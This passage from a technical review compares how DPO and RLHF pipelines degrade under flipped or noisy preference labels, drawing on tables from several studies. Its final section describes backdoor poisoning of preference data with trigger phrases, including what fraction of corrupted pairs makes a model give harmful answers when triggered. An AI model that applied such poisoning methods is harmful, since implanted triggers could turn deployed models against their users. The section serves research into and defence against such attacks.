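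The task is also unusually easy, because a policy has to learn only one quality, sentiment, and both methods reach the top of the scale when the labels are clean. By the earlier rule that random flips act like lost data, 10,000 pairs with 40% flips are equivalent to about 400 clean ones. That may be plenty for learning to sound positive but far too few for learning to give good medical or legal answers. The experiment also tests only one flip rate, in a range where small changes in noise can have large effects.

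### What the corrected losses add

The correction in the last row of the table combines the loss on the label as given with the loss on the reversed label:

$$\hat{\mathcal L} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\mathcal L(y_w, y_l) - \varepsilon\,\mathcal L(y_l, y_w)}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

At a flip rate of 40%, the corrected loss is three times the ordinary loss minus twice the loss on the reversed label. Averaging over correct labels (60%) and flipped ones (40%) cancels the unwanted terms and leaves the clean loss. The correction doesn't identify wrong labels, and it strengthens the influence of each one because it adds $\varepsilon/(1-2\varepsilon)$, here 2, to every pair's weight in the update. It works only if there are enough pairs for the errors to average out.

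The correction restored DPO to its clean score and recovered 0.16 of the 0.21 that PPO had lost. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues show that the same formula applies to both losses, so it gives RLHF no advantage over DPO. Both versions of the correction used the true flip rate, which a developer would have to guess.

Label smoothing treats every label as only probably correct by adding a fraction of the loss on the reversed label to the training loss. It raised PPO's score from 0.78 to 0.87 but lowered DPO's from 0.88 to 0.83. When 40% of labels are flipped, a smoothing rate of 40% reduces the largest possible margin from 0.41 to 0.08. If small margins were the main reason for PPO's weak result, smoothing should have lowered its score further. Perhaps smoothing stopped the reward model from fitting individual wrong labels, but the experiment cannot confirm this.

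IPO, whose fixed target limits how strongly it fits any label, scored 0.82 at the end of training, below ordinary DPO. SLiC, which stops widening a pair's margin once it is large enough, scored 0.90. Limiting the fit to each label therefore did not reliably help on this task.

### Dialogue and summaries

Wang and colleagues used larger models and harder tasks. They trained reward models and DPO policies from Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) and Qwen3 (1.7 billion), on Anthropic's dialogues about helpfulness and on summaries of Reddit posts. They flipped 0%, 20% or 40% of the labels, in addition to any errors already in the data. GPT-5 then compared each method's responses with those of the reference policy on 1,000 test prompts. On a sample of 100 prompts, three human judges gave one of the DPO policies a win rate of 62.6%, close to GPT-5's 62.0%.

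In the main experiments, the reward model did not train a policy. The reference policy wrote 20 responses to each prompt, and the reward model picked the one with the highest score, a procedure called best-of-20 sampling. These are the win rates with the ordinary losses:

| Model and task | Method | 0% | 20% | 40% | Drop from 0% to 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, dialogue | Reward model | 80.0 | 78.3 | 69.7 | 10.3 |
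| | DPO | 85.4 | 80.4 | 69.8 | 15.6 |
| Llama, summaries | Reward model | 79.4 | 76.4 | 69.1 | 10.3 |
| | DPO | 72.2 | 64.6 | 56.1 | 16.1 |
| Qwen, dialogue | Reward model | 63.4 | 55.5 | 43.9 | 19.5 |
| | DPO | 75.4 | 68.2 | 58.2 | 17.2 |
| Qwen, summaries | Reward model | 81.3 | 76.2 | 63.3 | 18.0 |
| | DPO | 73.9 | 65.4 | 54.5 | 19.4 |

The reward model lost fewer points than DPO in three of the four settings. On average it lost 4.4 points at 20% flips and 14.5 at 40%, compared with 7.1 and 17.1 for DPO. This is some evidence for the smoothing claim, but best-of-20 sampling optimizes only weakly against the reward model. It can make a response at most 20 times as likely as under the reference policy, which limits how far it can exploit the reward model's mistakes. It also uses only the order of the scores, so flips that shrink every margin without changing the order don't affect it, though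 they do weaken a policy trained on the scores with a fixed $\beta$.

The result also depends on whether a drop in win rate is measured in percentage points or log odds. A fall from 85% to 80% reduces the odds of winning from 5.7 to 4.0, and the same proportional reduction takes a win rate of 55% down to 46%. Five points near the top of the scale can therefore represent as much lost quality as nine points in the middle. In log odds, the reward model still lost less than DPO in both Llama settings. With Qwen, the two methods lost about the same on dialogue, and the reward model lost slightly more on summaries.

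The training settings may also have favored the reward model. DPO trained for three passes over the data, and $\beta$ stayed at 0.1 for dialogue and 0.5 for summaries at every flip rate. In the experiment by Huang and colleagues, DPO's win rate fell with each additional pass even without added flips. A shorter run might have improved DPO's results here too, with or without added flips.

### Reinforcement learning on a noisy reward model

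In a smaller experiment, Wang and colleagues did train policies on the reward models, using Qwen and the dialogue data. They used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that samples several responses to a prompt and favors those that score above the group's average. The table also includes results for a loss they designed to correct for flipped labels, again as win rates against the reference policy.

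| Method | 0% | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model and GRPO, ordinary loss | 55.0 | 54.0 | 48.5 |
| DPO, ordinary loss | 75.4 | 68.2 | 58.2 |
| Reward model and GRPO, corrected loss | 60.3 | 58.7 | 56.5 |
| DPO, corrected loss | 83.4 | 81.2 | 73.0 |

With the ordinary loss, GRPO's win rate fell 6.5 points between 0% and 40% flips, and DPO's fell 17.2. GRPO's drop was also smaller on the log-odds scale. Yet DPO had the higher win rate at every flip rate, and DPO with 40% of labels flipped did better than GRPO with none. Without flips, GRPO was only five points above 50%, and noise eliminated that lead, while DPO kept about eight points of its 25-point lead. A developer with these data would therefore choose DPO.

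GRPO's low starting point is probably due more to the reinforcement learning than to the reward model. With the original labels, best-of-20 sampling won 63.4% of comparisons on the same task, while GRPO won 55.0%. Wang and colleagues sampled only two responses per prompt for GRPO, which gives it little to compare. In its usual form, GRPO also divides by the spread of scores within the group, so with two responses the higher-scoring one gets the same advantage regardless of the gap in scores. Shrinking margins hardly matter under this rule, but a pair that the noisy reward model scores almost equally counts as much as a pair with a clear difference.

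With 40% of labels flipped, the order reversed, with GRPO winning 48.5% and best-of-20 sampling 43.9%. A policy that has learned little from its reward model is harmed less by a bad one, but this insensitivity is not useful because the policy also gains little from a good one.

PPO lost more than DPO in the IMDb experiment, but GRPO lost less than DPO in this one. The IMDb experiment is the better test of the drop because both methods did equally well on clean labels. But it used only one flip rate and a simple task, so it would be a mistake to treat either result as typical.

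The corrected loss in the table works differently from the one in the IMDb experiment. For a pair with margin $\Delta$, it is

$$-\log\frac{e^{\Delta}+a}{e^{\Delta}+1}, \qquad a = \frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}.$$

If the model contradicts a pair's label by a margin of 5, the ordinary loss gives the pair a weight of 0.99, while the loss corrected for 20% flips gives it 0.02. The corrected loss gives its largest weight, one third, to pairs whose labels the model contradicts only slightly. Training with the corrected loss therefore almost ignores the labels that look most wrong, whereas the ordinary loss gives them the most weight.

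This correction raised the win rate in both pipelines. Even when no labels had been flipped, GRPO gained 5.3 points and DPO gained 8.0, which could be due to errors in the original labels or a general reduction in overfitting. Wang and colleagues also searched for the best $a$ at each flip rate, while the ordinary losses had no such setting to tune. At 40% flips, the correction increased DPO's lead over GRPO from 9.7 to 16.5 points, so the explicit reward model did not benefit more than DPO.

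The experiments also included flips that were more common among close calls, identified from the scores of an already trained reward model. In theory such flips do less harm than uniform ones, but the results barely changed. DPO's win rate with Qwen on dialogue was 68.7% at an average flip rate of 20% and 56.4% at 40%, compared with 68.2% and 58.2% under uniform flips. The reward models did one to two points better than under uniform flips, which is within sampling error. An average of 40% leaves little room to concentrate the flips unless some pairs have flip rates above one half.

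### How DPO declines as more labels are flipped

The evidence on flip rates is more systematic for DPO alone. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* used the 770-million-parameter T5-Large for summarization and dialogue, with an 11-billion-parameter reward model as the ground truth. The reference policy wrote eight responses to each prompt, which were grouped at random into four pairs, and the reward model labeled each pair before any noise was added. The labels at 0% noise therefore contain no errors by the test's own standard. The experiments covered noise rates up to 50%, with five to ten runs at each.

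The win rate fell slowly at first, then steeply once more than 40% of labels were flipped. With completely random labels it dropped below one half, so training left the policy slightly worse than the reference policy. A larger $\beta$ did not reduce the damage and sometimes increased it on the summaries. Higher dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, was clearly harmful. These results fit the earlier argument that a method helps against noise only if it weakens the effect of wrong labels more than that of correct ones.

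Removing pairs worked better, but only for some kinds of noise. The experimenters kept only the pairs whose two responses received clearly different scores from the large reward model. This improved the policy when the wrong labels were mostly on close calls, even though it removed more than half of the data. It did not help with random flips, because the remaining pairs had as large a share of wrong labels as the full dataset. Developers would also have to filter with a less reliable reward model, since they don't know which labels are correct.

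The paper tests only DPO but predicts the same pattern for PPO, IPO and SLiC, arguing that all of these methods optimize essentially the same objective. On IMDb, however, their final scores ranged from 0.78 to 0.90 at the same flip rate, so a shared objective does not guarantee that flipped labels will harm each method equally.

Luo and colleagues measured DPO's decline with a more recent model, the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. They trained low-rank updates for two passes over 19,852 pairs from UltraFeedback and repeated each run with three random seeds. They compared each policy with one trained by DPO on the same pairs without added flips, so a 50% win rate means the flips did no harm. A separate reward model judged responses to 2,000 prompts.

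| Method | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.0 | 45.9 | 41.7 | 34.5 |
| DPO with label smoothing | – | 43.9 | 36.6 | 29.9 |
| DPO with the correction for a known flip rate | – | 49.4 | 46.6 | 40.0 |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8 | 53.7 | 54.2 | 54.0 |
| Reliability-weighted DPO | 52.8 | 53.4 | 53.7 | 55.1 |

Ordinary DPO's win rate fell by about four points with each of the first two 10% increases in flipped labels and by seven with the third. Standard deviations across seeds were less than two points, so the decline is not an accident of one run. The opponent is a fully trained policy, so a win rate of 34.5% does not mean that training made the model worse than the reference policy.

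The correction that restored DPO's full score on IMDb recovered only about a third of the performance lost when 30% of labels were flipped. Label smoothing again made DPO worse. Both methods used the true flip rate, so a poor noise estimate does not explain their weak results.

The last two methods in the table handle each pair individually, and their win rates did not fall. During training, *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) compares each pair's implicit margin with the typical margin to calculate how far to follow the label, reverse it, or treat the pair as a tie. Reliability-weighted DPO only reduces the weight of pairs whose labels conflict with the model's ranking. With 30% of labels flipped, both methods finished about 20 points above ordinary DPO. A policy can therefore withstand a large share of random flips without a separate reward model.

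It is less clear why these methods work. Reliability-weighted DPO detected only about 30% of the flipped labels, so most of them kept their full weight. PLC-DPO did just as well, although its corrections fell on flipped pairs no more often than chance. With the original labels, both methods also beat ordinary DPO. They may be limiting overfitting in general, which would reduce the harm from wrong labels even when the methods cannot identify them.

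### Changing the structure of the reward model

Most of these corrections change only the loss as a function of the margin, so they can work in either pipeline. An explicit reward model also allows changes to how the score itself is built. In the standard design, the final layer adds up thousands of features of the response, each with a positive or negative weight. Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, replace this with

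$$r(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \theta_k(x,y)\,\Phi_k, \qquad \theta_k \ge 0,\;\; \Phi_k \ge 0.$$

Here $\theta_k$ measures how strongly factor $k$ is present in the response, and $\Phi_k$ is that factor's value across all responses. The model learns a probability distribution for each. Training rewards a good fit to the labels but penalizes departures from a prior that favors a few active factors. A factor that explains only a handful of labels may therefore add more to the penalty than it improves the fit. If wrong labels are scattered at random, this should make them harder to memorize.

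The design is less suited to errors that follow a pattern. If annotators often prefer the longer answer by mistake, length can explain thousands of labels and so become one of the active factors. Duan and colleagues argue that the penalty on the shared values $\Phi_k$ suppresses such misleading cues, and they report less exploitation of the reward model and better performance on unfamiliar data. Those results matter for RLHF, but they don't isolate the effect of flipped labels.

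DPO has no obvious equivalent, because its implicit reward comes from token probabilities and has no separate scoring layer to redesign. Being able to redesign that layer is an advantage of a separate reward model, but the standard reward model is no less sensitive to noise unless developers actually do so.

### Why slopes from different papers cannot be subtracted

The difference between DPO's decline in one paper and a reward model's decline in another may not reflect the benefit of the reward model, because even one method can give very different results in two similar experiments. Cho and colleagues tested PLC-DPO at flip rates of 10%, 20% and 30%, and it won 65.6%, 71.3% and 61.9% of comparisons with DPO trained on unflipped labels. Luo and colleagues used the same starting model, the same judge and the released settings, and got about 54% each time.

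The first experiment trained for one pass and the second for two, and they used different test prompts. The first used Vicuna, a set of 80 general questions, for which the standard error is about five points. That is too small to explain the whole 17-point gap at a flip rate of 20%. If changes in training length and test prompts can move one method's result this far, a difference of a few points between two methods from different papers means very little.

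The measured drop in win rate also depends on the opponent. Wang and colleagues compared their policies with the reference policy, which a trained policy usually beats easily. Luo and colleagues used an opponent as strong as the policy trained on unflipped labels. A win rate near 50% falls the most for a given loss of quality, so the same decline in quality looks steeper against the stronger opponent.

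The flip rates are not equivalent either, because added flips come on top of errors in the original labels. If a quarter of those labels are wrong, a curve from 0% to 40% flips covers 25% to 45% wrong labels. The first policy on the curve is then already damaged by noise, and most of the curve lies in the range where performance falls quickly. The value of $\beta$ also ranged from 0.01 for Luo and colleagues to 0.5 in the T5 experiments, which changes how strongly the policy acts on an error of a given size.

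Results vary widely even within one paper. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, flipping 20% of the labels lowered scores by 1.7 to 7.9 points for the reward models and by 5.0 to 8.5 points for DPO, depending on the model and the task. The methods differed by only 2.7 points on average, less than the spread among either method's results. Reliably detecting a difference that small would require testing both methods with the same model, data and judge over several training runs.

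## Experiments with poor responses and unreliable supervision

The experiment most favorable to explicit reward models varied the quality of the responses in the dataset and didn't flip any labels. *Filtered Direct Preference Optimization* (Morimura, Sakamoto and colleagues, 2024) found that poorer responses hurt DPO but not RLHF.

### Poor responses with correct labels

The experiments started from a 160-million-parameter model and prompts from AlpacaFarm, a collection of general instructions. The model generated two responses to each prompt for a low-quality dataset and 16 for a high-quality one. In the high-quality dataset, the best response was the chosen one, and the rejected one was picked at random from the other 15. A mixed dataset took half its prompts from each. A "gold" reward model ranked the responses and later scored the trained policies, so every label was correct by the standard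 used for evaluation.

The low-quality set consists of the starting model's ordinary responses, so its average shows how well the model wrote before preference training. Measured from that average, the gold scores were:

| Dataset | Chosen responses | Rejected responses | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| High quality | +1.72 | −0.12 | 1.84 |
| Mixed | +1.12 | −0.32 | 1.43 |
| Low quality | +0.51 | −0.51 | 1.03 |

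Morimura and colleagues then trained policies on the high-quality and mixed data using DPO and RLHF, with five runs of each. For RLHF, they used PPO with a 70-million-parameter reward model trained on the same pairs. DPO's average gold reward was lower with the mixed data than with the high-quality data, while RLHF's was about the same with both. But RLHF's overall reward was only comparable to DPO's.

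The training settings leave some doubt about the size of that benefit. Morimura and colleagues chose them to maximize DPO's performance and kept $\beta$ at 0.1 for both methods and both datasets. A better-tuned PPO policy might have gained more from the high-quality data, and could then have lost more with the mixed data. Mixing also narrowed the gap between chosen and rejected responses, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of that gap from the effect of response quality.

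### How a poor chosen response can harm DPO

DPO raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, even if both are poor. Morimura and colleagues argue that wrongly suppressing a good response does little harm, because the model can usually write other good ones. Promoting a poor response is worse because probabilities sum to one, so part of the increase is taken from better responses.

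They support this with a calculation for one small training step. A change $\Delta\theta$ in the parameters changes the probability of a response by about

$$\Delta\pi_\theta(y) \approx \pi_\theta(y)\,\Delta\theta^\top\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y).$$

Suppose the gradients for the two responses are equal in length and at right angles. The DPO step then changes the two log probabilities by equal amounts in opposite directions. If the chosen response is four times as probable as the rejected one, it gains four times as much probability as the rejected one loses. The remaining three quarters of the gain must come from other responses, some of which may be better than either.

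The mechanism is plausible but incomplete. Morimura and colleagues found that the assumptions largely held for 120 pairs of continuations from GPT-2 Large, but all the continuations came from one very open prompt, "Let's talk about". Two answers to a factual question share more wording, so their gradients should be more alike. The calculation also implies that the chosen response always becomes more probable, but Xiao and colleagues noted that its probability often falls during DPO training.

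PPO avoids this problem because it uses the stored responses only to train the reward model. Suppose two responses give the boiling point of water as 90 °C and 50 °C, and the label correctly favors 90 °C. DPO may make 90 °C more probable at the expense of 100 °C. A reward model trained on the same pair learns to score 90 °C above 50 °C. If it has learned from other pairs to recognize the right figure, it will score 100 °C above both, and PPO can reinforce that answer whenever the policy generates it.

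A flipped label removes this advantage, because it teaches the reward model that 50 °C is better than 90 °C and so corrupts the scores that PPO relies on. Poor responses with correct labels still contain accurate information about which answers are better. In both of Morimura and colleagues' conditions, the reward model learned only from correct labels, so they did not test how well RLHF copes with wrong ones. When Ray Chowdhury and colleagues flipped 40% of the labels at random on film reviews, PPO lost more than DPO.

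### Does the quality of the chosen response matter most?

In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) found that DPO's performance consistently rose when they improved the chosen responses and kept the rejected ones fixed. Varying only the rejected responses had little effect. Performance also rose when they improved the chosen responses but held the quality gap between chosen and rejected responses constant, which makes it less likely that the narrower gap alone explains DPO's decline in the earlier experiment.

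Their theory describes the policy that minimizes the DPO loss. If chosen responses follow a distribution $\pi_w$ and rejected ones independently follow $\pi_l$, this policy is

$$\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y\mid x) \propto \left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x).$$

With $\beta = 1$ and rejected responses drawn from the reference policy, DPO reproduces the distribution of chosen responses, so its output can be no better than the chosen responses in the data.

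This formula does not explain why RLHF would be less sensitive, because with equally flexible networks, fully trained RLHF would reach the same policy.

Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, found that response quality mattered much less. They split UltraFeedback by the strength of the models that wrote the responses and trained a 13-billion-parameter model with DPO on 10,000 prompts from each group. The average benchmark scores were 57.3 with responses from the strongest models, 58.1 from the middle group and 57.5 from the weakest. They concluded that GPT-4's judgments about which response was better mattered more than the strength of the models that wrote the responses.

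That would make label quality the more important concern for DPO, but the test is weak. The starting model already scored 56.8, and none of the three groups raised that by more than 1.3 points, while the full dataset raised it by 4.2. Gains this small would make a real effect of response quality hard to see. Ivison and colleagues ran this comparison only with DPO, so it can't show whether PPO responds differently.

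### Unreliable demonstrations and comparisons

Annotators who struggle with a task tend to make mistakes in both their own answers and their comparisons. Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025), in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision*, simulated this by having small language models supervise larger ones. A small model wrote example answers, which the larger model learned to imitate in supervised fine-tuning. A classifier built from the same small model then compared pairs of the larger model's responses. The tasks were school mathematics, database queries and following instructions safely.

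After fine-tuning on the faulty demonstrations, the larger models outperformed the small models that had supervised them. DPO then improved them little or not at all, and sometimes made them worse. When a 2-billion-parameter model supervised a 7-billion-parameter one on mathematics, accuracy fell from 35.9% after the first round of DPO to 34.1% after the fourth. When the comparisons came from a judge with access to the correct answers, DPO improved the model, even after fine-tuning on faulty demonstrations. Errors in the comparisons were therefore a major reason DPO had failed.

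Before each round, the policy generated new responses for the classifier to compare, which gave DPO one of RLHF's usual advantages. DPO still failed when the classifier's judgments were unreliable, because new responses can't correct mistakes that the classifier keeps making.

Ye and colleagues did not run PPO, which they list as a limitation. Their suggestion that RLHF may no longer be the best use of comparisons under unreliable supervision goes beyond their evidence, which concerns DPO. A reward model trained on the same comparisons might have learned the same errors, but nobody tested this.

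They also tried three losses intended to handle noisy preferences. After four rounds, accuracy was 34.1% with ordinary DPO, 34.6% with IPO, 35.3% with label smoothing and 33.9% with the correction for random flips. They suggest that these losses helped little because the small model's mistakes were systematic. If a small model always makes the same error in long division, its wrong labels don't average out across the dataset.

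### The best beta depends on how reliable the feedback is

Ye and colleagues varied $\beta$ with comparisons that came entirely from the small classifier, half from the classifier and half from the perfect judge, or entirely from the perfect judge. With the perfect judge alone, smaller values of $\beta$ consistently gave better results. As the comparisons became less reliable, small values did more harm, and with the classifier alone, DPO helped only within a narrow range of larger values.

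A model that has learned from faulty demonstrations needs large changes, which in DPO require a small $\beta$. But a small $\beta$ also lets wrong comparisons change the policy more. A large $\beta$ limits that damage but leaves many of the original errors in place.

By contrast, the earlier paper *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* found that a larger $\beta$ did not reduce the harm from random noise and sometimes increased it. The type of error may explain the difference. With plenty of data, random flips mostly shrink the margins, and a larger $\beta$ further weakens the policy's response to those margins. Systematic errors can produce large margins in the wrong direction, which a larger $\beta$ keeps the policy from following too far. A developer therefore can't determine which way to adjust $\beta$ from the flip rate alone.

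The best value of $\beta$ for PPO also depends on the quality of its feedback. Ivison and colleagues found that lowering $\beta$ sharply reduced overall performance with a 13-billion-parameter reward model, but that it could be set lower with a 70-billion-parameter one. They used 0.05 with smaller reward models and 0.0325 with larger ones.

Ye and colleagues also recruited people through an online platform and gave them one to two minutes to write each answer and 30 to 60 seconds to make each comparison. DPO improved quickly and then leveled off with a small $\beta$, and improved slowly with a large one. The results looked most like those from simulations with faulty demonstrations but reliable comparisons. The time limits apparently made writing much harder without making judging very unreliable, so the human study offers little evidence about the effects of wrong preference labels.

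### PPO and DPO on real datasets

If a reward model protects against the wrong labels already present in real datasets, PPO's lead over DPO might be larger on poorer ones. Ivison and colleagues trained both methods from the same 13-billion-parameter model on five datasets, using the same labeled pairs for each method. The scores are averages over six categories of benchmarks:

| Training data | DPO | PPO | PPO's lead |
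|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 54.7 | 55.9 | 1.2 |
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 | 0.6 |
| HH-RLHF | 57.8 | 57.9 | 0.1 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 | 0.3 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 | 1.2 |

PPO did better than DPO on all five datasets, by 0.7 points on average. Each method's score differed by 6.3 points between the best dataset and the worst, so PPO's lead was the same on both. Pan and colleagues cite this paper among their evidence that DPO is more sensitive to data quality than PPO, but these averages show no such difference.

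The safety scores are more favorable to PPO. Ivison and colleagues suggest that the volunteers who labeled Chatbot Arena generally preferred more toxic responses, which is a systematic labeling error for the purposes of a safety test. Training on these labels lowered the safety score from 91.8 to 67.3 with DPO and to 79.4 with PPO. PPO still gained 5.5 points on instruction following, compared with 6.6 for DPO. This is the best sign in these experiments that RLHF can limit the harm from bad labels. But it comes from one dataset, and DPO trained for three passes over the pairs while the reward model trained for one, so early stopping could explain some of the difference.

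Results in the same paper suggest that large reward models may overfit bad labels too. Adding several other datasets to UltraFeedback raised a 13-billion-parameter reward model's score on reasoning tests from 65.0 to 78.1 but lowered a 70-billion-parameter model's score from 74.8 to 65.9. Ivison and colleagues suspect that the larger model had enough capacity to fit noisy StackExchange pairs.

PPO may hide some of this damage, because its policies were surprisingly insensitive to the reward model's measured accuracy. The extra data raised the 13-billion-parameter reward model's overall RewardBench score by 19 points, yet the average score of the policy trained with that model fell by 0.6. If large improvements in a reward model hardly help the policy, moderate damage from wrong labels might also have little effect. But PPO would then also gain less from better labels.

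### Safety data and the problem of attribution

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, found a much larger gap on SafeRLHF, a dataset with separate labels for helpfulness and safety. Starting from a 7-billion-parameter model that gave safe responses 41.6% of the time, PPO reached 99.5% and DPO only 55.4%. They then changed DPO's training in steps:

| DPO training | Safe responses | Helpfulness |
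|---|---|---|
| Original setup | 55.4% | −4.19 |
| Fine-tuning on safe responses first | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| Also removing pairs with two unsafe responses | 80.8% | 2.46 |
| Also removing pairs with two safe responses | 95.8% | −2.86 |

Xu, Fu and colleagues describe the removed pairs as noisy or controversial, but the labels on these pairs are not necessarily wrong. When both responses are unsafe, the label may correctly identify the less harmful one. DPO still makes one unsafe response more probable relative to the other, which is the problem Morimura and colleagues describe. Removing the pairs with two safe responses made the policy safer but much less helpful, presumably because the policy had learned from these pairs which safe answers were useful.

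The first change in the table, which reduced the mismatch between the starting model and the dataset, raised the share of safe responses by 16 percentage points without changing any labels. DPO also reached 99.7% safe responses after two rounds of training on fresh responses that a learned reward model had labeled, though its helpfulness stayed far below PPO's. Most of the original safety gap could therefore have come from unsuitable responses rather than wrong labels.

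A small example in the same paper shows how PPO can have an advantage unrelated to label noise. The dataset has one pair, in which response A is preferred to response B, and the reference policy never generates a third response, C. The DPO loss depends only on the relative probability of A and B, so a policy that generates A 10% of the time and C 90% of the time can minimize it. The penalty for diverging from the reference policy keeps PPO from generating C, so it always generates A. But the penalty doesn't protect against a wrong label, and if the label is flipped, PPO always generates B.

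Raheja and Pochhi likewise use coverage to explain why PPO outperforms DPO when the preference data are not diverse. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a 2025 book, mentions a related explanation for DPO's lower performance ceiling, which is that DPO learns from responses that earlier or other models wrote. Both explanations would apply even if every label were correct.

PPO's lead also varies between experiments on the same data. On HH-RLHF, Ivison and colleagues found a lead of 0.1 points, while Xu, Fu and colleagues found that GPT-4 preferred PPO's responses in 42% of comparisons and DPO's in 30%, with the rest tied. In a comparison by Dai and colleagues that started from a 7-billion-parameter Alpaca model, PPO did worse than DPO because the policy exploited errors in its reward model. HH-RLHF has the same amount of label noise in every experiment, so differences in tuning and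 testing must account for much of the variation.

None of these comparisons can show how much performance either method lost to wrong labels, because the flip rate is unknown. The datasets also differ in their prompts, responses and annotators' standards.

The programming experiments by Xu, Fu and colleagues come closest to a noise-free comparison, because test cases determined which programs were correct. A 34-billion-parameter model solved 38.6% of introductory problems before PPO or DPO training, 44.4% after PPO and 34.2% after DPO on its own samples. PPO's reward came directly from the tests rather than from a learned reward model, so its ten-point lead over DPO can't be due to a reward model smoothing out wrong labels. Whatever caused that lead may also explain some of PPO's lead on noisier datasets.

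## Deliberately corrupted preference data

Experiments with random flips show only the effect of a typical set of wrong labels, but an adversary may choose the most damaging set. If an adversary can reverse up to $K$ labels, the bounds in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* must hold for every possible set of $K$ or fewer flips.

Many experiments also use a trigger, a fixed phrase in the prompt, and reverse labels only on prompts that contain it. The model should then behave normally until a user types the phrase. Suppose 0.5% of the pairs contain the trigger and the flip rate among them is 100%. In theory, both RLHF and DPO would learn the reversed preference for prompts with the trigger. Random flips at the same overall rate would only lower a 90% preference to 89.6%.

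Corrections designed for random flips do little against this kind of corruption. In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 7B on HH-RLHF with some corrupted pairs and measured how much the trigger lowered the helpfulness and harmlessness of its answers. The average drop was 30.0 points with DPO and 28.6 with the correction that had restored DPO's full score on film reviews. IPO had the smallest drop, 22.7 points, but its behavior without the trigger also changed more than DPO's. Fu and colleagues did not test explicit reward models.

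One defense in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* protects against the worst case by discarding the $K$ pairs whose reversal could affect training most, whether or not anyone has reversed them. This loses useful information if their labels were correct.

### The 0.5% and 4% figures

*Is Poisoning a Real Threat to LLM Alignment?* (Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) is widely quoted as showing that corrupting 0.5% of the preference data is enough to compromise DPO, while PPO requires at least 4%. The 0.5% figure applies only to specially selected examples, but *SAFER* (2025) repeats it without saying so. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (Sanderson, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites the Pathmanathan paper as establishing that DPO is more vulnerable than PPO, a broader conclusion than that paper's experiments support.

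Pathmanathan and colleagues trained three 7-billion-parameter models on 42,537 pairs from Anthropic's harmlessness data, so 0.5% is about 212 pairs. Each corrupted pair had a trigger in the prompt and a reversed label. They either picked the pairs at random or selected those likely to influence DPO most. GPT-4 then rated the harmfulness of the responses to prompts with the trigger, from 1 to 5. These are the ratings for Llama 2 7B:

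| Corrupted pairs | Random, 2 epochs | Selected, 2 epochs | Random, 5 epochs | Selected, 5 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1.99 | 2.09 | 2.26 | 3.42 |
| 1% | 1.98 | 2.50 | 2.20 | 3.46 |
| 4% | 2.45 | 4.18 | 3.43 | 4.24 |
| 5% | 2.93 | 3.98 | 2.93 | 4.32 |

When the corrupted pairs were chosen at random, DPO also needed about 4% to 5% corruption before its responses became clearly more harmful. Corrupting a selected 0.5% of the pairs had almost no effect after two epochs, but after five it had as much effect as corrupting 4% at random. Gemma 7B was more vulnerable and showed a clear effect after two epochs. Selecting the pairs also required inside knowledge of the model, and the most influential examples for Llama 2 were almost entirely different from those for the other two models.

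The PPO figure comes from an earlier paper, *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023), which actually put the threshold at about 5%. Rando and Tramèr found that 3% was enough if they ran PPO for two epochs instead of one, or corrupted only prompts on a single topic.

Both studies used the same dataset and included Llama 2 7B, but their training procedures differed. Pathmanathan and colleagues trained low-rank updates with DPO for up to five epochs, whereas Rando and Tramèr usually ran PPO for one. More training made the corruption more effective in both studies, so the longer training could account for part of the gap between 0.5% and 5%. Results for one model also may not carry over to another. Fu and colleagues used DPO to train 22 models on data meant to make them mention certain names. The trigger raised the frequency of those names by less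 than one percentage point in one model and by 82 points in another.

Pathmanathan and colleagues also ran their own small comparison, with 10% of the pairs corrupted at random. They trained a reward model for one epoch and ran PPO for another, and they trained with DPO for two epochs. The two methods produced similarly harmful responses. But 10% is well above the thresholds for random corruption, so the test could have missed a difference at lower rates. They did not test PPO with corrupted pairs that were selected rather than random.

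The methods may differ mainly in how much an attacker gains by choosing which pairs to corrupt. Rando and Tramèr found that, against an explicit reward model, corrupting the pairs with the largest reward gap worked about as well as corrupting random ones. Selection greatly increased the harm to DPO, and Pathmanathan and colleagues suspect that PPO is harder to target because it learns in two stages.

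The evidence for that difference is still limited. At 3% corruption, corrupting the pairs with the largest reward gap lowered the accuracy of Rando and Tramèr's reward model on prompts with the trigger to 29%, compared with 38% for random pairs. At 0.5%, random pairs did more damage, lowering accuracy to 42%, compared with 49% for the selected pairs. *SAFER* also cites an attack on reward models that flipped only 0.3% of the labels. A different way of selecting pairs might therefore work better against PPO, and Pathmanathan and colleagues leave the search for one to future work.

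Without a trigger, the attacks on DPO needed far more corrupted data. For Mistral 7B, reversing a selected 25% of labels did about as much harm as reversing a random 50%. The 0.5% figure is therefore weak evidence of how ordinary labeling mistakes affect DPO, since those mistakes share no trigger.

### How many pairs it takes to impose a policy

A theoretical analysis in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (Nika, Nöther and colleagues, 2025) supports the opposite conclusion. It calculates how many preference pairs an adversary must add for training to produce a policy close to a chosen target. The analysis assumes linear rewards, log-linear policies, and an adversary who knows the whole training setup and can write pairs with any features the attack requires.

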